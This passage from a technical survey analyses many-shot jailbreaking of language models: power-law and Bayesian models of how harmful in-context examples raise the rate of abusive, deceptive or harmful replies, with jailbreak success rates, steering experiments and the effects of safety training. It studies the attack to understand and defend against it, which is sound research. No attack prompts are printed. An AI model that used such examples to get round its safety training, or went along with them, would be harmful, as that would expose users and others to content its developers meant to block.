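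In this account, additional examples make the average less noisy but do not push the model any harder, because the expected value is the same after one example as after a hundred. The researchers add a second mechanism that is closer to a push. The attention head also gives some weight to the token that marks the start of the text. As examples accumulate, this token's share shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, again with an exponent of 1, so the examples gradually displace a fixed influence.

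Some measured exponents differ from 1. In the graph of harmful requests to Claude 2.0, NLLs lie between about 400 and 560 with 1 to 64 examples. Even a straight line falling from the top of that range to the bottom on log-log axes would have a slope of only about 0.08. A high floor could hide a larger exponent, but a curve with an exponent of 1 covers 95% of the distance from its one-example value to its floor by the 20th example, so it would look sharply bent. The toy model shows that attention can produce a power law, but it doesn't explain the measured slopes.

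Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, object to the derivation on other grounds. They argue that it must have missed the actual mechanism, because it predicts leveling only at high example counts, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the derivation is an approximation for large *n* and makes no prediction about the first few examples.

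### Why NLL is not the rate of misbehavior

The law describes the probability of one prepared answer, not of misbehavior in general. For an answer *a\** that complies with a harmful request, the NLL splits into two parts:

$$-\ln P(a^*) = -\ln P(\text{comply}) - \ln P(a^* \mid \text{comply})$$

The first part measures how unlikely the model is to comply, and the second measures how hard the exact wording is to predict if it does.

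For long answers, the second part makes up most of the total because it grows with every token. Anil and colleagues report totals of about 400 to 560 nats (the unit of NLL when the logarithm is natural) for harmful requests. A model that complies only once in a thousand times has a reluctance term of 6.9 nats, less than 2% of such a total.

The change in the rate of harmful replies shows roughly how much of the fall in NLL could come from reduced reluctance. Between 8 and 64 examples, Claude 2.0's rate on deceptive requests rose from 1.2% to 36.7%. If every question had the average chance of a harmful reply, the reluctance term would have fallen by about 3.4 nats. By comparison, a 5% drop in an NLL of 500 is 25 nats. The rest would have to come from the length and style of the answers, which the model also learns from the examples.

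This is an inference from the paper's procedure, and the researchers did not measure the two parts separately. The calculation could also understate reluctance. NLL averages the logarithms of probabilities, so a few questions with a tiny chance of compliance can raise the average a lot. If the model would comply with a question once in 10 trillion tries, that question's reluctance term is 30 nats, and examples could remove most of it without producing any harmful reply.

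Several other results fit the inference, however. Even if the line continued at the steepest slope consistent with the graph, the prompt would need more than 10³⁵ examples before the NLL of a harmful answer fell to 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Yet Claude 2.0 passed a 50% rate on deceptive requests at 128 examples.

The slopes also suggest that the NLL of the prepared answers does not control the rate. The NLL lines for the four categories are close to parallel, so if NLL controlled the rate, the categories should stay in the same order as examples are added. But the rates for deception and discrimination cross between 32 and 128 examples.

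Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment comes closest to separating the two. With the invented role markers, the NLL of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B still fell as examples accumulated, on all three sets of harmful requests. Yet at the longest prompts, two other models acting as judges rated at most 1% of replies inappropriate on each set, compared with 21% to 46% with the standard markers. On the insult test, the slope was −0.013 in both formats, but the judges rated 96% or 97% of replies inappropriate with the standard markers, and 73% or 54%, depending on the judge, with the invented ones. The NLL can therefore fall with almost no jailbreaks, and formats with equal slopes can produce inappropriate replies at different rates.

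Yes/no questions largely avoid this problem because the answer is a single word, so the model has no paragraph of prose to learn. Examples may still teach it to reply with a bare "yes" or "no" where it would otherwise have explained itself or declined to answer. The personality curves run roughly from an NLL of 10, where the model gives the unwanted answer a probability of about 0.005%, to an NLL of 0.001, where the probability is 99.9%. The best evidence for a power law in behavior therefore comes from answers to personality questions, and the evidence from requests for harmful help is much weaker.

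### Three shapes for the end of the curve

When an answer has only two possible values, its NLL depends on the log-odds *L* of the unwanted one:

$$\text{NLL} = \ln(1 + e^{-L}) \approx e^{-L} \quad \text{when } L \text{ is large}$$

The tail of the curve, where the behavior has become likely, therefore shows how the log-odds grow with the number of examples. Three simple assumptions lead to three different tails.

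Under the Hill equation, the log-odds rise by the same amount with each doubling, so that $L = h(\ln n - \ln n_{50})$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{NLL} \approx \left(\frac{n_{50}}{n}\right)^h$$

This is the power law with $\alpha = h$, $C = n_{50}^{\,h}$ and $K = 0$. If the behavior's probability levels off below 100%, $K$ is the NLL at that ceiling.

If each example instead adds the same amount *b*, as separate and equally strong pieces of evidence would, then $L = L_0 + bn$, where $L_0$ is the log-odds with no examples. The tail is an exponential:

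$$\text{NLL} \approx e^{-L_0}\,e^{-bn}$$

In between are cases where each example adds less than the one before, but the discount is milder than in the Hill equation. If $L = L_0 + bn^c$, with *c* between 0 and 1, the result is a stretched exponential:

$$\text{NLL} \approx e^{-L_0}\,e^{-bn^c}$$

On log-log axes, only the Hill curve ends in a straight line. The other two bend downward, the exponential more sharply. In a power-law tail, the effect of each additional example falls steeply. The *n*th example adds about *h*/*n* to the log-odds, so the 100th adds about one-tenth as much as the 10th.

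The three curves are hard to tell apart in the middle. In the next table, they all pass through a 20% rate at 25 examples and 50% at 100. The stretched exponential has *c* = 0.5.

| Examples (n) | NLL, Hill curve | NLL, stretched exponential | NLL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| 1,600 | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 10⁻¹² |

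At 400 examples the corresponding rates are 80%, 94% and 99.6%, and an experiment with a few hundred replies could distinguish them. The harmful-request series for Claude 2.0 stops at 205 examples, with a top rate of 73%, before the curves' tails separate. The psychopathy series goes far enough, and its straight lines favor the Hill curve, provided each question follows the same law as the average.

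Tests on newer models cover the other end of the curve. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both pictures and text, using up to 12 harmful examples. In their simplest formula, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds that the model is in a "harmful mode". They reported that success rises with every increase in the count, as the formula predicts. But the steps are not equal when their success rates for image-based attacks are converted to log-odds.

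| Model | Rate at 0, 4, 8 and 12 examples | Added log-odds, 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16%, 34%, 44%, 52% | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 20%, 39%, 47%, 56% | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26%, 49%, 58%, 65% | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24%, 44%, 51%, 63% | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The first four examples add two to three times as much as the next four. A ceiling could explain part of this difference, since the formula allows a model in the harmful mode to refuse some requests. Apart from that, the examples provide overlapping evidence.

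Zhang and colleagues' second formula for overlap subtracts a penalty for each pair of similar examples. If the penalty is constant, the formula can't extend to long prompts, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. If each example adds 0.2 and each pair subtracts 0.01, the total peaks at about 20 examples and returns to zero at 41, whereas Claude 2.0's rates were still rising at 205 examples.

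### Comparing the curves on real models

Arora and colleagues compared four candidate curves on the same test: the power law, the bounded power law, a logistic curve, and a law derived from Bayes' theorem by treating examples as evidence about the task. The logistic curve has the S-shape of the Hill equation, but they applied it to NLL instead of the rate.

They ran seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Three were yes/no personality tests, two were reasoning benchmarks, and one was a set of harmful requests they built from HarmBench. For each model and question set, they wrote 50 prompts that filled the context window and recorded the probability of the expected answer after each example. They discarded the last tenth of each curve because many of the models deteriorated as their windows filled.

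They measured error as the typical gap between the fitted and actual probabilities, divided by the average probability. To test forecasting separately, they trained small models on artificial data, fitted each curve to the first part of the results and used it to predict the rest. The table gives the averages, and those in the last column come from their results for models of five depths.

| Curve | Fit to real models | Forecast from first 5% | Forecast from first 10% |
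|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.062 | 0.042 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.081 | 0.061 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.049 | 0.044 |

On real models, most of the differences between curves were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law's small advantage over the power law comes from one of the 42 pairings, Gemma 7B on harmful requests, where the error was 0.42 for the Bayesian law and 0.63 for the power law. Without that pairing, both laws have an average error of 0.156.

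The errors depended much more on the type of question than on the type of curve. On the personality tests, all four curves had errors of about 0.11 or less. On the harmful requests, the errors ranged from 0.19 to 1.23, and for Gemma 2B the typical gap was larger than the average probability. Nearly two-thirds of the total error came from this one set.

Arora and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase, "Here is how", instead of scoring whole harmful answers, which would have meant summing over hundreds of tokens. But every harmful example in the prompt began with that phrase, so a model could learn the opening without becoming much more likely to finish the answer.

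The power law has one weakness that the averages don't show. On the personality tests, the other three curves fitted the largest Llama model's results closely, with errors between 0.008 and 0.015, while the power law's errors were between 0.014 and 0.018. Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar gap. A wrong curve shape should be visible in very good fits to clean data, and these fits favor curves that also level off at low counts.

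Forecasting is the more relevant test for anyone who wants to use the example count as a dose. The Bayesian law forecast best when fitted to only the first 5% of the curve. When fitted to the first 10%, it was still the most accurate for the two shallowest networks, but the power law was the most accurate for the three deepest and had the lowest average error. These forecasts were for toy models learning artificial sequences, and Arora and colleagues ran no equivalent test on real models. Several curves with different tails can therefore describe the existing data about equally well, and a good fit is poor evidence for any mechanism.

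### Power laws that come from averaging

An average can follow a power law even if none of the quantities averaged does. A well-studied case is repeated attempts, in which a model tries the same problem or receives variations of the same harmful request many times, and one success is enough. The number of attempts, *k*, corresponds to the number of examples in a many-shot prompt.

If a problem has a probability *p* of success on each attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. Yet earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request did fall exponentially, and the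 power law in the average came from the spread of difficulty among them.

Suppose that the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of complete failure is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. The easy problems drop out after a few attempts, and the average comes to depend on an ever smaller group of very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. For a large number of attempts, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the share of problems with success probabilities near *p* is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ as *p* approaches zero, apart from some technical conditions.

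Llama 3 8B was the exception, and its results supported the explanation. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the allotted attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

Examples in a prompt are not independent attempts, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the same arithmetic can. Suppose that the NLL of each final question falls exponentially, as $e^{-bn}$, and that the rates *b* are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The average NLL is then

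$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.2n}}{0.2n}$$

The average across questions is 0.05 at 100 examples and 0.005 at 1,000, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. For a question with the average rate of 0.1, the value would already be below 0.0001 at 100 examples. Here α describes the mixture of questions, not how quickly the model learns to answer any one of them. Two models could have different slopes because a few questions are unusually hard for one of them.

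The mixture need not produce an exact power law, either. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied repeated attempts on five open models and found that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate. In Biroli's model, the logarithms of the success rates form a bell curve across requests, and this distribution has too few extremely hard requests to keep the exponent constant. The drift is slow enough that a limited stretch of the curve can look like a straight line. Biroli could predict the results at 10,000 attempts with parameters fitted to 100 or fewer.

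Anil and colleagues fitted NLLs averaged over many final questions and many draws of examples. Plotting each question separately, with enough draws to reduce the noise, would help show whether the power law describes the model's response to each question or results from averaging over the test set. If the separate curves are straight on log-log axes, doubling the number of examples has a constant effect on each question. If they bend downward while the average stays straight, the logarithm of *n* is a convenient dose scale for the average but the wrong one for every individual question.

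## Examples as evidence about the task

A fitted curve can forecast how a model's behavior will change as examples accumulate, but it doesn't explain why examples change behavior. One influential explanation is that the model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of writer produced it. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers, and identifying the kind of writer improves its predictions. A prompt full of abusive answers looks like a conversation with an abusive assistant, so the model continues it as one. Researchers call this account Bayesian because the model's predictions would follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

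On this account, a model in effect assigns a probability to each task or persona before it processes any examples (the prior) and a revised probability afterward (the posterior). Researchers often call these probabilities beliefs and usually infer them from the model's answers.

### Where the inference could come from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use short biographies as their example. In such texts a name usually comes before a nationality, and a nationality before an occupation. A model that has learned this pattern can complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after reading that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Nobody trained it to answer questions from examples. It only needs to recognize what the sentences have in common, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. Its prediction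 is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int P(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\;P(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

As examples accumulate, the weight should concentrate on the concept behind them.

A list of examples doesn't read like a normal document. After "German", a biography might move on to the person's occupation, while a list of examples moves on to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still converge on the best answer as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the error from these unnatural transitions. Longer examples also help because they carry more information.

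The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining text perfectly and that the text came from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. It also assumes that the concept behind the examples appeared in pretraining. If the same reasoning applies to many-shot jailbreaks, the examples select an abusive or deceptive kind of speaker that the model already learned to imitate, rather than teaching it to be abusive or deceptive.

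Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. But the order of the examples affected the results, and in some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few. Neither effect fits a simple account in which every example adds evidence.

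### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that only two personas matter: a target persona *T*, which behaves as the examples do, and the default assistant *D*. If the examples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are independent once the persona is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two:

$$\frac{P(T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{P(D \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(x_1 \mid T)}{P(x_1 \mid D)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(x_n \mid T)}{P(x_n \mid D)}$$

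Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$L_n = L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(x_i \mid T)}{P(x_i \mid D)}$$

$L_0$ is the prior log-odds, and each term in the sum is the evidence from one example. Suppose the prior odds are about 1 to 400, so $L_0$ is −6, and each example is three times as likely under *T* as under *D*. Each example then adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. After five examples the log-odds are −0.5, which is a 38% probability of *T*, and after six they are 0.6, or 64%.

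An example that is equally likely under both personas adds nothing to the total, however shocking its content, and one that is more likely under the default assistant subtracts from it. If *T* always produces the unwanted behavior and *D* never does, the log-odds of the behavior equal $L_n$.

This would make total evidence the dose. Evidence has a true zero, and amounts of it add up, so it forms a ratio scale. The number of examples would be an accurate proxy for the dose only when every example carries the same amount of evidence.

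### Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law

Arora and colleagues turned this sum into a formula that they could fit to real curves. For two tasks, the probability of the next answer after *n* examples is a weighted average:

$$P(n) = w_n\,P^+ + (1 - w_n)\,P^-$$

$P^+$ is the probability that the task behind the examples gives to an example of the matching kind, and $P^-$ is the probability that the alternative task gives to it. The weight $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the matching task, and its log-odds are

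$$L_n = \ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn\,\ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors of the matching task and the alternative. The efficiency coefficient *K* allows an example to count for more or less than one full update, because examples span several tokens and differ in how informative they are.

If $P^+$ is 1 and $P^-$ is 0.05, a full update adds 3.0 to the log-odds. With a *K* of 0.064, close to one of the values Arora and colleagues estimated, each example adds only 0.19. A model with prior log-odds of −6 then needs about 32 examples to reach even odds.

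As *n* grows, the probability of the answer approaches $P^+$, so $P^+$ is its upper limit. $P^-$ is harder to estimate because experimenters never observe it directly, and Arora and colleagues warn that parameters like it are easy to overfit.

The estimated priors were checked on small models trained on artificial text, where the true priors were known. The text came in equal shares from five sources, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. The estimated efficiency also rose with the length of the examples, as it should if longer examples carry more evidence. The same check can't be done on a commercial model, because nobody knows its true priors over personas.

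### Combining examples with steering

A stronger test changes the prior separately from the examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to do so with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern, or vector, to a model's internal activity. They built each vector from the average difference in activity between answers that match a persona and answers that don't. Their formula combines the strength of the steering, *m*, with the number of examples, *N*:

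$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

On this reading, the constant *b* is the prior log-odds, *a* is how much one unit of steering changes that prior, and γ sets the strength of the evidence from the examples. The exponent α discounts later examples.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions from the collection that Anil and colleagues had used. The sets test for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "yes" is the answer that matches the persona for half of the questions, so a model can't match the persona just by repeating one word. Bigelow and colleagues used 25 example counts from 0 to 128, drew 100 random prompts for each count, and averaged the probability of the matching answer. For each model and question set, they fitted the four parameters to 725 of these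 averages, one for each combination of example count and 29 steering strengths.

The formula also predicts the crossover, the number of examples at which the two answers become equally likely:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering is 6², or 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers it to 4², or 16.

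| Examples (N) | Log-odds without steering | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

The steering has the same effect on the log-odds in every row, but the number of examples needed to match it changes. In a prompt with no examples, it has the same effect as adding 4 examples, and in a prompt with 16, it has the same effect as adding 20 more. A small amount of steering can also change the behavior dramatically near the crossover, while the same amount far below it has almost no noticeable effect.

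Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitting it to the rest and predicting the missing results. Across the five question sets, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Predicted and actual crossovers had a correlation of 0.97. The same tests on Qwen 2.5 7B gave correlations of 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossovers, and on Gemma 2 9B they gave 0.97 for both.

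These are impressive results for a formula with four parameters, and the design is close to the grid that conjoint measurement requires. But each prediction was for a steering strength near others in the fitted data, at example counts already in that data, so the test doesn't show whether the formula can predict results for longer prompts. Correlation also misses some errors, since predictions that are consistently too high can still correlate perfectly with the results. Many of the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, where any S-shaped curve would fit well.

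Steering also works only within a limited range. At high strengths, the model's answers drifted toward 50% even with many examples in the prompt, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The fit doesn't establish that steering changes a prior, because anything that adds a constant to the log-odds would produce the same fit. For example, steering could make the model more willing to misbehave without changing what it infers about its role.

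### Why later examples count for less

In the simple sum, 100 examples supply 100 times as much evidence as one. With an α of 0.5, they supply only 10 times as much. Bayes' theorem doesn't require this discount, and Bigelow and colleagues introduced it to match the power laws in earlier experiments. They assumed that the NLL of the *n*th answer, above its floor, falls as $A n^{-\alpha}$, and used the running total as the measure of evidence:

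$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The result is a stretched exponential, which does not reproduce the power law used to derive it. In the worked example without steering, going from 100 to 400 examples cuts the NLL of the matching answer from 0.018 to less than 0.000001. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would only halve it. This difference can't be seen in the probabilities, because both curves stay above 98% over this range. The high correlations therefore don't show which curve is right at large numbers of examples.

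Evidence can be worth less because examples overlap. Two answers from the same source on similar subjects are less informative than two unrelated ones, just as interviews with two members of one household tell a pollster less than interviews with two strangers. For normally distributed evidence, if any two examples have a correlation of *r*, then *n* examples are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

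independent ones. With an *r* of 0.1, 10 examples are worth about 5, 100 are worth about 9, and no number is worth more than 10. An ideal Bayesian learner would apply this discount itself.

Averaging across questions can also produce a discount. Suppose every question starts at log-odds of −6, and each example adds 0.5 on half the questions and 0.05 on the rest. No individual question has a discount, but the log-odds of the average rate rise by 4.9 over the first 12 examples, 1.1 over the next 12, and another 1.1 over the following 96. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, so part of their α could reflect differences among questions or prompts.

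Whatever its cause, the discount also appears in newer models. A square-root rule (α = 0.5) describes Zhang and colleagues' results with 0 to 12 harmful examples well. With its one parameter fitted to the gain from the first four examples, the rule predicts the total gains at 8 and 12 examples to within about 0.1 for all four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. That is only two predictions per model, and a ceiling on the success rate could produce a similar curve.

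The right scale for measuring dose depends on how examples are discounted. Arora and colleagues' *K* discounts every example by the same factor, so each one adds the same amount of evidence and the scale is *n*. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula the scale is $N^{1-\alpha}$, and in the Hill equation it is the logarithm of *n*. The next table gives the crossover under each rule for models that start at different log-odds, with the rules set to agree on a crossover of 36 examples when the log-odds start at −6. For the logarithmic rule, the starting point is the log-odds after one example.

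| Dose scale | Start at −4 | Start at −6 | Start at −8 | Start at −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 24 | 36 | 48 | 72 |
| Square root of the number | 16 | 36 | 64 | 144 |
| Logarithm of the number | 11 | 36 | 119 | 1,296 |

Experimenters could use steering to choose among these rules. If each unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds, the crossovers at evenly spaced steering strengths should be evenly spaced on the right dose scale.

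### What safety training changes

Safety training that moves a model from −6 to −12 in the table makes the bad persona about 400 times less likely at the start. If *n* is the right scale, this only doubles the number of examples a jailbreak needs, but on the logarithmic scale it raises the number from 36 to 1,296. The jailbreak remains possible on either scale, because some number of examples will be enough as long as the prior isn't zero and examples keep adding evidence without limit. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind, by Wolf and colleagues in 2023: if a model performs Bayesian inference, a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior it is capable of.

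Anil and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this account. They tracked the power law for insults through both stages of post-training (supervised training on sample replies and reinforcement learning), and the power law for deceptive answers through reinforcement learning only. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, which made the unwanted answers less likely at any given number of examples, but neither reduced the slope.

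They then trained models specifically against the jailbreak. For supervised training, they paired many-shot prompts of up to ten examples with harmless replies and tested the trained model on prompts of up to 30 examples. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot ones. Again the intercept rose and the slope hardly changed. The floor of the curve didn't move much either. In Bayesian terms, training made the bad persona less probable before the model saw any examples, but the examples remained about as strong as evidence for it.

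Anil and colleagues also ran the reverse test, with examples of good behavior. After enough supervised training, these examples no longer made good replies more likely. The Bayesian account can explain this result, because if a model already gives the good persona a probability close to 1, more evidence for that persona can barely raise it.

However, the intercept is an imperfect measure of the prior, because these NLLs depend heavily on how the prepared answers are worded. During the targeted reinforcement learning, the NLL of harmless prepared answers also rose, which Anil and colleagues attribute to a growing difference between the model's own replies and the prepared ones. That difference could also raise the intercept for harmful answers without any change in the prior. They tested a related explanation, that reinforcement learning had changed how sharply the model concentrates its probability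 on a few continuations, and ruled it out as the main cause.

Arora and colleagues studied the question using shorter answers. They fitted their law to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained-only Base and the post-trained Instruct. They concluded that post-training lowers the prior probability of harmful behavior but doesn't stop a model from learning it through examples. Other parameters also changed. Each personality test has two ceilings, one for examples that show the trait and one for examples that show its absence.

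| Test | K, Base | K, Instruct | Ceiling, Base | Ceiling, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 85% | 39% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61% and 62% | 99% and 100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53% and 62% | 98% and 100% |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61% and 63% | 99% and 100% |

On the personality tests, efficiency is two to four times lower in the Instruct model than in the Base model. This does not necessarily mean that Instruct learns more slowly, because the evidence per example also depends on $P^+$ and $P^-$. The Base model's curves are also a weak basis for comparison, because their ceilings are not far above the 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no" and the model's performance deteriorated in long prompts.

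The row for harmful requests is more surprising. Post-training appears to have cut the ceiling on the probability by more than half. Anil and colleagues had named a lower ceiling, which they expressed as a higher floor on the NLL, as one of two changes that could defeat the jailbreak. But this ceiling applies only to the opening phrase "Here is how", and a model can comply using different words.

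In Arora and colleagues' small artificial models, the amount of training seemed to matter. They fine-tuned each model on text from only one of its five sources. The prior shifted abruptly toward that source after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more. The models' predictions within the other sources also changed. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, altered the predictions for all five sources, including the favored one. Arora and colleagues suggest that post-training may leave a real model's knowledge intact because it uses far less computing power than pretraining. This reason weakens as developers use more computing power for post-training.

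Ackerman and Panickssery found that targeted training can flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of about 4,000 ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts ending in an appropriate reply. Half of the many-shot prompts used invented role markers. Training changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001. On two sets of harmful requests not used in training, the slopes became slightly positive, so more examples made the harmful answers a little less likely. On a third set, from the same source as the training prompts, the slope was still −0.011. On every set, judges found at most 4% of the trained model's replies to the longest prompts inappropriate.

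The training did not impair in-context learning in general. The model could still learn to label digits as odd or even from examples alone, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But its replies in long, ordinary conversations got worse by one measure. Judges who compared the two versions side by side preferred the original.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and Anil and colleagues' to the invented markers. Without the markers, their trained model did not generalize beyond its training data. Prompt length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested on prompts with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and tested on at most 48, so their model never faced a prompt with more examples than it had seen in training.

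The Bayesian account can explain a flat slope. Training on many-shot prompts that end in a refusal adds another hypothesis to the model's inference, that this is a conversation in which someone shows the model bad answers and it declines to follow them. A series of bad answers is as likely in that conversation as in one with a badly behaved assistant, so the examples no longer help to distinguish the two. The training would then have changed the evidence that examples carry as well as the prior. But an account that can explain both a constant slope and a flattened one predicts neither unless researchers specify the hypotheses in advance.

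### Whether the updating is really Bayesian

Arora and colleagues found that non-Bayesian curves fit their data about as well as Bayesian ones, so they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. A more direct test is to check for properties that any Bayesian learner must have.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one called the martingale property. They illustrate it with a drug trial of 100 patients, halfway through. A model that has seen the first 50 results could predict the next patient's outcome directly. It could also make up results for other patients, add them to its prompt and then predict. The made-up results contain no new information, so on average the two predictions should agree:

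$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$$

If a model gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery, its predictions after generating 20 more patients should still average 60%. This is a necessary condition for exchangeability, which means the order of the results makes no difference.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data with models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held when the models generated short series of new data, but their predictions drifted over longer series. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. Falck and colleagues concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

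The drift has limited relevance to many-shot experiments, where researchers, not the model, supply every example. Sensitivity to order is a bigger problem. If the same 64 examples have different effects in different orders, neither the count nor any sum over the examples can give the total evidence.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order affects the predictions and ask how much accuracy this costs. They measure the cost in bits, as the extra NLL that a model incurs compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. For examples whose order carries no information, they proved that the average cost over all orders splits into two parts:

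$$\text{average cost of one order} = \text{cost after averaging the predictions over orders} + J$$

The term *J* is never negative, and it is zero only when order makes no difference. A model whose predictions are nearly ideal therefore can't be very sensitive to order.

Chlon and colleagues then tested two Qwen 2.5 models on sequences of random symbols. After 256 symbols of two kinds, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on the next prediction was 0.020 bits higher than an ideal predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. These gaps are small compared with the 1 bit of loss from predicting a fair coin toss, but the models behaved as if they had much less evidence than they were given. By a standard approximation, an ideal predictor would do about as badly as the smaller model if it could use only 32 of the 256 symbols, and about as badly as the larger one if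 it could use only 52.

On short sequences, the predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to a rule that simply copies the observed frequencies. The two rules converge with more symbols, so the comparison becomes less informative. On a harder task, where the 7-billion-parameter model had to continue a numerical relationship between three variables, the excess loss after 100 examples was 0.318 bits.

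Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, offer a theoretical defense. They divide a model's error into the part that comes from imperfect pretraining and the part that would remain even for an ideal Bayesian predictor. In their setting, uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially as examples accumulate, which corresponds to log-odds that rise in proportion to *n*, with no discount. But the proof covers a simplified network that gives every example equal weight, so the order of the examples can't affect its predictions. The proof therefore doesn't answer Falck and colleagues' objection, which concerns real models that are sensitive to order.

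The evidence about personas comes from a narrow range of tests. Bigelow and colleagues' main results are for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters choosing between "yes" and "no". They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, where the correlation was again 0.98, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. When the models had to learn scrambled labels for financial news, with three options instead of two, the correlation was 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

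Requests for harmful help are a harder case because a model can refuse, comply, comply with warnings, or give a deliberately vague answer, and each response could belong to a different persona. Bigelow and colleagues list their restriction to two-way concepts as a limitation. With several personas, the same examples can raise the probability of one while lowering that of another, so a single log-odds value no longer describes the model's state.

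## What else changes as examples are added

In the Bayesian account, adding examples shifts the model's behavior because the examples carry evidence. Adding examples also changes the prompt in other ways. A prompt with 128 examples is about 16 times as long as one with 8, so any opening instruction is much farther from the final question. It also covers more subjects, repeats the same layout more often, and gives the model more information it could reuse in its answer. All of these increase with *n*, so any of them could be the cause of an effect attributed to the number of examples.

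### Whether any of these could produce the curve alone
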